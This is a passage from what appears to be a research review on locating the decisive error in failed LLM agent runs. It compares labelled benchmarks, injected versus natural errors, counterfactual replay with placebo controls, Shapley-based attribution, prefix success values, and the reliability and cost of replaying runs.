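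The τ-bench runs also show how much a judge's score depends on knowing the labeling convention. GPT-4o tended to blame an early step and scored below the last-step rule in all three groups. Naagarajan and Streif then gave another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, the same airline runs with and without an explanation that an omission is labeled at the point where the agent gave up. The explanation raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on the 8B agent's runs and from 5% to 31% on the 70B agent's, so a large part of the original error came from applying a different convention. Even with the explanation, the judge did slightly worse than the last-step rule on the 8B agent's runs and much worse on the 70B agent's.

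Only six of the 30 comparisons between a method and its baseline showed a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In all six, judges were looking for the first wrong step in a written mathematics solution rather than in an agent's trace. A step's position in these solutions is little help in guessing where the first error is.

The 30 comparisons don't rule out effective failure attribution, because they cover only methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves. Many of these were simple, and specialist models whose weights are unavailable could not be rerun. When Naagarajan and Streif applied the correction to ten published results on Who&When, six showed a clear gain. RAFFLES scored 51.6% on the short runs, where always naming the first step scores 15.9%, and CHIEF beat the last-step rule by 17 points on the long runs. Zhang and colleagues' best results did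 not show a clear gain, and their best result on the long runs was below the last-step rule.

Three rules are also a fairly weak baseline. Always naming the second step scores 26% on the short Who&When runs, just above the 25.4% that Naagarajan and Streif list as the original benchmark's best score. RAFFLES still scores far above this harder baseline.

### Errors that researchers insert

Benchmark builders can avoid arguments about the label by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro*, released in July 2026, takes a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step and injects an error there. Xu and Gao (2026) explain in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that the injection is an extra instruction in the agent's prompt at that step, and that the agent then continues. The collection has 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, covering text, images and video. According to *CatchBench*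 (2026), each run has labels for the responsible agent, the decisive step and the kind of error.

Injecting an error makes its location certain but leaves some doubt about what caused the failure, because an agent that resumes from the same step without an injected error may sometimes fail by chance.

The larger worry is that injected errors may be recognisable in ways that natural ones are not. Xu and Gao tested this with a simple classifier that scores each step from its words, without access to the task or any other step. It can't detect contradictions between steps, such as an agent declaring a book ready to be placed after an earlier step reported it missing. On ALFAgent, a text-game agent in the collection, the classifier still found the injected error in all 311 runs from the reasoning alone, while GPT-4.1, given whole runs, found 59%. On a second agent, smolagents, the classifier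 found 95% of the errors in 3,276 runs.

The classifier may be accurate because the injected instruction leaves traces in the agent's wording, or because the agent states its mistake so plainly that one step exposes it. Xu and Gao's tests don't distinguish between these explanations. Deleting recurring phrases such as "repetitive loop" left the classifier's accuracy at 98%, so it doesn't depend on a few giveaway phrases.

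Another flaw in ALFAgent's runs, certainly an artefact, is that the resumed steps after the injected error contain no written reasoning. A rule that names the last step with any reasoning is therefore right in 310 of 311 runs.

Models trained on these labels learned to depend on the boundary between the error and the empty steps after it. Xu and Gao trained two small Qwen models, which scored at least 99.7% on runs from tasks they had not seen. When the researchers filled the empty steps with ordinary reasoning about the task, without moving the error, the smaller model lost 98 to 99 points and the larger one lost 31 to 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost 4 and 9 points. A leaderboard based on the original runs would have shown the trained models 41 points ahead of GPT-4.1.

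AFTraj, a collection released with *AgentForesight* (2026), contains both injected and natural failures, so the two can be compared more directly. *AgentForesight* injects an error by choosing a random step and a fault from a catalogue, then either rewriting that step or letting the agents continue from the corrupted point. Natural errors are less evenly spread. In TraceElephant, the decisive steps of Magentic-One and SWE-Agent are concentrated early in the run.

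The methods in the next table process AFTraj's failures as they unfold and output a step when they first detect an error. The word classifier again takes one step at a time as input. The probe is another classifier, trained on the internal activations of a small language model.

| Method | 55 natural failures | 108 injected failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
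| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| Word classifier | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| Probe | 30.9% | 77.8% | 62.0% |

Xu and Gao calculate that the probe ranks first only if injected errors make up more than 63% of the test. The actual share is 66%, so a slightly smaller one would have put another method first. The overall ranking is misleading for a developer who wants to diagnose natural failures, because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are far better at diagnosing these than either trained classifier.

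The kind of task may account for part of the contrast, because all the coding failures are injected, while most failures by tool-using agents are natural. Among the tool-using agents alone, the gap between injected and natural failures was much smaller for both trained classifiers and could have been due to chance. In a larger sample of 468 failures by tool-using agents, the words of a step still helped to locate injected errors but not natural ones. Injected errors are therefore useful for testing whether a judge can detect a known fault, but a high score on them is weak evidence of how well the judge would do on natural failures.

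### What to report alongside accuracy

A benchmark should state which definition its labels follow and include that definition in the judge's prompt. If people made the labels, the benchmark should report their agreement before discussion next to the judges' scores. If the environment allows replay, the benchmark should add the share of failures with a verified decisive step, because labels for the other failures may only record a convention.

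The best positional rule should appear in the same table as the methods. Xu and Gao recommend adding a predictor that is given only a single step, reporting injected and natural failures separately, and moving any suspicious cue while leaving the error in place, as they did with ALFAgent's missing reasoning. They tested moving a cue on only one agent, so it is unclear how often judges depend on such cues elsewhere.

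Comparing two methods by overall accuracy can hide which failures each one gets right. On 168 runs of a video agent, GPT-4.1 found 27 errors that always guessing the last step would miss, but missed 39 that the guess would find, so it was 7 points less accurate overall. Reporting both counts shows that GPT-4.1 could still diagnose failures that the guess could not.

The scoring formula can also reward indiscriminate blame. In Aegis, a benchmark where the judge must name every faulty agent in a conversation, an F1 score gives partial credit. Blaming every agent scores 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When the judge must name exactly the right set, blaming every agent succeeds in 1.5% of conversations and GPT-4.1 succeeds in 20.7%.

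Even with these additions, a judge that gives a different but defensible answer still counts as wrong. Benchmarks could avoid this by storing more than one label per run. In the refund run, step 3 could be labeled as the earliest useful correction, step 5 as the missed check and step 6 as the irreversible action. Each question could then specify which of these the judge should identify.

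## Locating the decisive error by re-running the agent

A developer can test a diagnosis without any label by making the proposed correction and letting the agent carry on. This is counterfactual replay. To test whether step 3 was the error in the refund run, the developer would:

1. Restore the shop's records and the agent's history to their state just before step 3.
2. Replace the agent's action, so that it opens the 2026 policy instead of the 2024 one.
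3. Let the same agent continue to the end without further help.
4. Repeat this several times and count how often it pays 8 euros.
5. Do the same with the agent's original action.

The placebo replay keeps the original action. Even after opening the 2024 policy, the agent might succeed on another attempt because it notices the date or the reviewer catches the error. Successes that would have happened without changing the action should not count as evidence for the diagnosis.

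Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turn this into a score called causal repair. Let $Y_j(t,a')$ be 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds after action $a'$ replaces the original action $a_t$ at step $t$, and 0 if it fails. With $k$ continuations of each kind, the score is:

$$\mathrm{CausalRepair}(t,a') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl[Y_j(t,a') - Y_j(t,a_t)\bigr]$$

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 4 of 5 continuations after opening the 2026 policy and in 1 of 5 after opening the 2024 one. The causal repair is 0.8 − 0.2, or 60 percentage points. But five continuations per policy are too few to establish whether the correction helped in a single case. If it made no difference and 5 of the 10 continuations succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about 21% of the time.

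### What diagnosis adds to a retry

An agent that failed once may succeed on the next attempt, so a diagnosis is useful only if acting on it works better than trying again. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of repairing 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Its replay tool, SymTrace, records the result of every model call and tool call. To replay a run, it restarts the system, supplies the recorded results up to a chosen point, and lets everything after that run live.

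SymTrace, a repair method, uses fixed rules and an LLM judge to check each entry of the trace for symptoms such as a repeated action or a violated constraint. When it finds one, it returns to that entry and adds an instruction suited to the symptom.

| Repair method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the task without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Restart after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
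| Restart with advice from a separate critic | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay from the last entry | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay from a random entry | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay from a suspicious entry, with an instruction | 1 | 20.15% |

The method that looked for symptoms repaired nearly three times as many failures as the best restart method, using a third as many attempts. General criticism of the final answer did not help. But the successful method differed from the random replay in both the point of intervention and the instruction given to the agent, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Replaying from the suspicious entries without the instruction would separate them.

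A re-run can also pass without fixing the original problem. One system had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the pages it retrieved didn't contain the observations it needed. An unguided restart didn't find them either, but it answered 30%, acknowledging that it was relying on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

A run can also succeed by luck. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs failed at least once when repeated.

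*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) shows why even a sensible repair should be compared with plain resampling. Resampling from a checkpoint recovered 16% of the runs that the paper's checks had flagged. Arithmetic errors were the main cause of failure, so one repair sent the calculation to a calculator that the agent already had, but this did not clearly beat resampling (p = 0.17).

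Replay can also help revise a diagnosis. *DoVer* (2025) treats an attribution as a hypothesis, edits the plan or message at the suspected step and resumes the run from there. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a correction that matches the suspected error, then uses any change in the outcome as evidence when finally deciding which step to blame.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that REFLECT ran its repairs at temperature 0 but its placebo and wrong-step controls at 0.2. Some of the difference between repairs and controls could come from temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are.

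### Grading diagnoses by whether they work

Canale and Soulis use causal repair to compare the models that make the diagnoses. Their agents work in a simulated back office for an online retailer. In one type of task, which closely resembles the refund example, the agent must work out compensation for late deliveries and choose between a current policy and an outdated one. A program checks the final records, down to the cent for refunds, so scoring doesn't require an LLM judge.

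The diagnosing model receives the whole trace and is told that the run failed, but not why. It must name one step and one action to replace it. The benchmark discards or shortens free text in that action, so the model can't repair the run by sending the agent a list of instructions.

The 62 failures in the test average 66 steps. Canale and Soulis kept only tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. They also replayed the agent's own action five times at the first irreversible step of each run, and excluded the run if more than one replay succeeded.

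Of the thirteen models tested, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Haiku scored 47.4, which would have moved it from last place to fourth.

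A small difference in the diagnosis can matter a lot. In one failed run, the agent had issued several refunds, but the checker flagged its email to the customer as missing or incomplete.

| Proposed correction | Models | Successes with correction | Successes with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
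| Step 34: look up one of the orders | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund 12.26 euros instead of 2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last diagnosis made things worse because it changed a refund that the checker had not flagged. The placebo succeeded between 0 and 3 times out of 5, depending on the step. Each diagnosis should therefore be compared with a placebo at the same step, since an average for the whole run could be badly wrong. Across the benchmark, replaying the original action at a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though Canale and Soulis had selected runs that seemed unlikely to recover.

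GPT-6 Astra most often chose the step that the other models preferred but came eighth in causal repair, so scoring the models by agreement would have ranked them differently. To compare with the positional baselines that do well on some labelled benchmarks, Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step of every run. Its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. Correcting the last step still often worked, perhaps because some of these agents finished without doing something they needed to do.

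No model repaired five of the failures. Some may have contained several independent mistakes, which one replacement action can't fix.

The benchmark covers one simulated company, and its agents use small models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failures. When Canale and Soulis tried a stronger agent, built on Qwen 3.8 Flash, they found only three tasks that it failed consistently. In the placebo replays of those three runs, the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so even a perfect correction could have gained only 40 or 20 percentage points. This kind of test is more informative about mistakes that an agent repeats than about the occasional failures of an agent that usually succeeds.

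### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they unfolded. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor read the run so far and the proposed action. It could allow the action or replace it, with at most one replacement per run. Canale and Soulis mixed the 62 failures with 25 runs that usually succeeded, without telling the supervisor which was which. They deducted 5 points for each intervention to discourage needless ones.

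GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but had the lowest score as a supervisor. On the same 62 failures, it scored 45.2 points on causal repair when diagnosing finished runs and 30.6 when supervising live, before the penalty for interrupting. Three other models were tested in both roles, and none showed a significant difference between them.

Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs. In 81% of them, it made the agent read something instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to intervene earlier. The agent still had to make the right decision afterwards and could repeat its mistake.

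Reading a document can still be the best available correction. A supervisor of the refund run could first intervene at step 6, when the agent is about to pay 16 euros. It couldn't know that the right amount was 8, because nobody had opened the 2026 policy during the run. Its best option would be to open that policy, and the agent would then have to recognise that the new rate replaced the old one.

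The two highest-scoring supervisors were Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model. Their scores were too close to tell which was better. If small models can supervise well, a company could afford to check every irreversible action. But DeepSeek mostly supervised agents built on the same model, which may have made their mistakes easier to recognise. It might do worse with other agents.

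### When two steps cause a failure together

Changing one step at a time can give confusing results when a failure requires two mistakes, like those at steps 3 and 5 that led to the refund.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, provides a way to divide the responsibility. The method treats a run as a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on earlier variables and on chance. At step $k$, the agent draws an action from its policy $\pi$, given everything in its current state:

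$$a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$$

A researcher can intervene by forcing a particular action, changing an observation, editing the history or switching to another model. The simplest intervention is to resample the action from the same state and let the agent continue from there. Repeating this many times estimates the probability of failure.

Redrawing an early action also gives the agent another chance at every later step. For example, redrawing the order lookup at step 1 might appear to rescue the refund only because the agent happened to choose the right policy at step 3 this time. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing still has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero, and calls that step the point of commitment.

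This rule can select a different step from the earliest-correction rule behind Who&When. If the reviewer would usually catch the wrong amount on a second try, the point of commitment is step 5, even though correcting step 3 would also have made the run succeed. The answer can also depend on the number of repetitions, because more repetitions can reveal a small effect at a later step.

For joint failures, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result among those who contributed to it. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when the steps in set $S$ keep their original actions and the agent redraws the others. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ steps, the share of step $i$ is:

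$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This is how much keeping step $i$'s original action raises the probability of failure, averaged over every order in which the steps could be fixed.

Suppose steps 3 and 5 each go wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, and the run fails only if both do. The probability of failure is 0.09 if both steps are redrawn, 0.30 if one keeps its original mistake and the other is redrawn, and 1 if both keep their mistakes. Keeping the mistake at step 3 therefore adds 0.21 if step 5 is redrawn and 0.70 if step 5 keeps its mistake. Step 3's share is the average of these, 0.455. Step 5 has the same share, and together they account for the full increase of 0.91, from 0.09 to 1.

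Redrawing one step at a time and adding up the effects would overstate the total. Redrawing step 3 lowers the probability of failure by 0.91, because it also leads to a fresh decision at step 5. Redrawing only step 5 lowers it by 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, which is more than the probability of failure itself.

Shah tested the Shapley method on an artificial model with this structure. The method estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one. Shah's tests show that the calculation works on synthetic models, where the causal structure and the answer are known. Shah did not validate it on real failures, so its accuracy there is still unknown.

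### Measuring the chance of success throughout a run

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* doesn't propose a correction. It estimates the agent's chance of success from different points in a failed run and looks for where that chance falls. A prefix is the run up to a given step, and its value is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there. With $h_t$ as the history after step $t$ and $B$ as the maximum number of steps:

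$$V(h_t) = \Pr[Y=1 \mid h_t, \pi, \text{budget } B-t]$$

The drop at each step, and that step's share of the total loss, are:

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\Delta_t}{V(h_0)}$$

Suppose the refund agent has an 80% chance of success until it opens the 2024 policy, a 30% chance after that, 10% after the reviewer's approval and 0% after the payment. Opening the policy, step 3, then accounts for 50 of the 80 points lost, or 62.5%. The approval accounts for 25% and the payment for 12.5%. A developer can see that the choice of policy contributed most to the failure and that the approval and payment also contributed.

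The main experiment used 47 failures by a coding agent built on Qwen3.6-27B. The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the failures, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code.

In one run, the agent investigated a spacing bug in the Matplotlib charting library. At step 6 it searched for the wrong part of the code, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. The agent adopted a wrong explanation of the bug at this step, though the search itself did no harm. Three of the four main LLM judges instead identified step 17 as the decisive error, where the agent first stated that explanation in full.

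In 30 of the 47 failures, no single drop accounted for half of the loss, so looking for one decisive step in those runs may be a mistake. Even in simulated runs with known success rates, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.

The values are more useful for deciding when to abandon a run and start again. The study estimated that restarting when a fresh attempt was clearly more likely to succeed would raise the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming the agent never restarts a run that was going to succeed. Restarting at the step an LLM judge blamed would lower the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. In 240 real restarts of failed runs, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

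A mistake that the agent makes every time causes no drop in its chance of success. If the refund agent always opened the first policy in the list, and that was always the 2024 one, its chance of success would already be low before step 3. Redrawing the action, as in Shah's method, would also have no effect because the agent would repeat the mistake. Replacing the action with the correct one would reveal the mistake.

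Part of the study's evidence against labels is that the agent's chance of success did not drop at 64 of 95 LLM-labelled steps. Some of those labels may still have identified real mistakes that the agent was likely to make anyway. The study limited this problem by choosing tasks that the agent solved in 2 to 6 of 8 attempts, but an agent can still be prone to a particular mistake on a task that it sometimes solves.

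### An effective repair may miss the original cause

A successful replay shows that a correction works, but the failure may have started earlier. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either correction, making the agent read the policy or fixing the refund, could earn full credit.

The second correction fixes only that run. Changing the 16-euro payment in the refund example to 8 euros would give the customer the right amount, but the agent would still be prone to opening outdated policies, and the next customer might receive the wrong compensation. To fix the system, the developer needs to know why the agent opened the 2024 document.

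One solution is to search for the earliest correction that works, following the rule behind Who&When. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests candidate corrections by replay and accepts the first that succeeds. Without a placebo, this method could mistake a harmless early step for the decisive error because the agent happened to avoid the real mistake later. *HPFA* probably reduces this risk by looking only at places where the failed run differs from a successful run on the same task.

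### Checking that the restored run is the same run

A replay may start from a slightly different situation without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked for this using 24 saved states from a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They used hashes, short fingerprints computed from data, to confirm that the restored copies were identical.

The copies behaved the same as one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not saved the environment's position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Saving this position as well removed every difference.

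Comparing several restored copies with one another would not have exposed this error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should report a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with an unedited reference run. According to their review, several methods already replay agents from intermediate steps, including DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay, but none reports this rate.

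The differences in their own test never changed the final grade. However, a fixed program, rather than a language model, chose the actions and retried failed calls. An LLM agent might react differently to a failed tool call, such as by giving up or trying another approach, but nobody measured this.

Comparing the corrected run with the placebo is fair if both start from the same restored state, even if that state differs slightly from the original. But if it does differ, the result may not apply to the run that failed. Canale and Soulis reduce this risk by using a deterministic environment and checking that every earlier observation matches exactly before they make a change.

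Re-running commands in real software does not always reproduce the original output. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* re-executed the recorded commands and compared their output with the original, after masking values such as times and temporary file names. For the main agent, 70 of 94 traces (74%) replayed exactly, compared with 72% for a second agent. Most of the others contained output that changed from run to run, such as random tokens, and the study excluded them.

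The web can change between the original run and the replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia answered a request the first time but refused it during the replay because there had been too many requests. The same failure recurred in 81% of SymTrace's replays, compared with 68% of complete reruns. SymTrace usually held only a small part of the run fixed, since 71% of the replays reused just two or three entries before going live.

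### Irreversible actions and cost

Re-running an agent can repeat a payment or send another email that can't be recalled. SymTrace avoids this for tool calls before the chosen step by supplying their recorded results. But replaying the refund task from step 3 would make live tool calls from that step on, and could pay the customer again at step 6.

The developer therefore needs a copy of the shop's systems with a simulated payment tool. The copy must respond as the real systems would, or the agent may succeed in the replay and fail in the shop. Shah does not cover tools with real side effects, and the refunds in ReplayRCA are only simulated. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *CausalFlow* (2026) re-executes the later steps where it can and otherwise predicts what would have happened. A prediction is easier to obtain than an actual run but is weaker evidence.

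Replay also takes a lot of computation. Scoring one diagnosis in ReplayRCA takes ten continuations, five with the correction and five with the original action. Testing one correction at every step of a 66-step run would take 660 continuations. Estimating prefix values took an average of 331 continuations per failure, 55 of them used to test the judges' labels. *AgenTracer* (2025) limits this computation by using replay only to label its training data.

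A developer with many failures could have an LLM read every trace and propose corrections, then replay only the corrections that would lead to a change in the system. In the refund example, ten continuations from step 3 would be worth running if the developer would otherwise rewrite the reviewer's instructions and leave the first agent opening the wrong policy.
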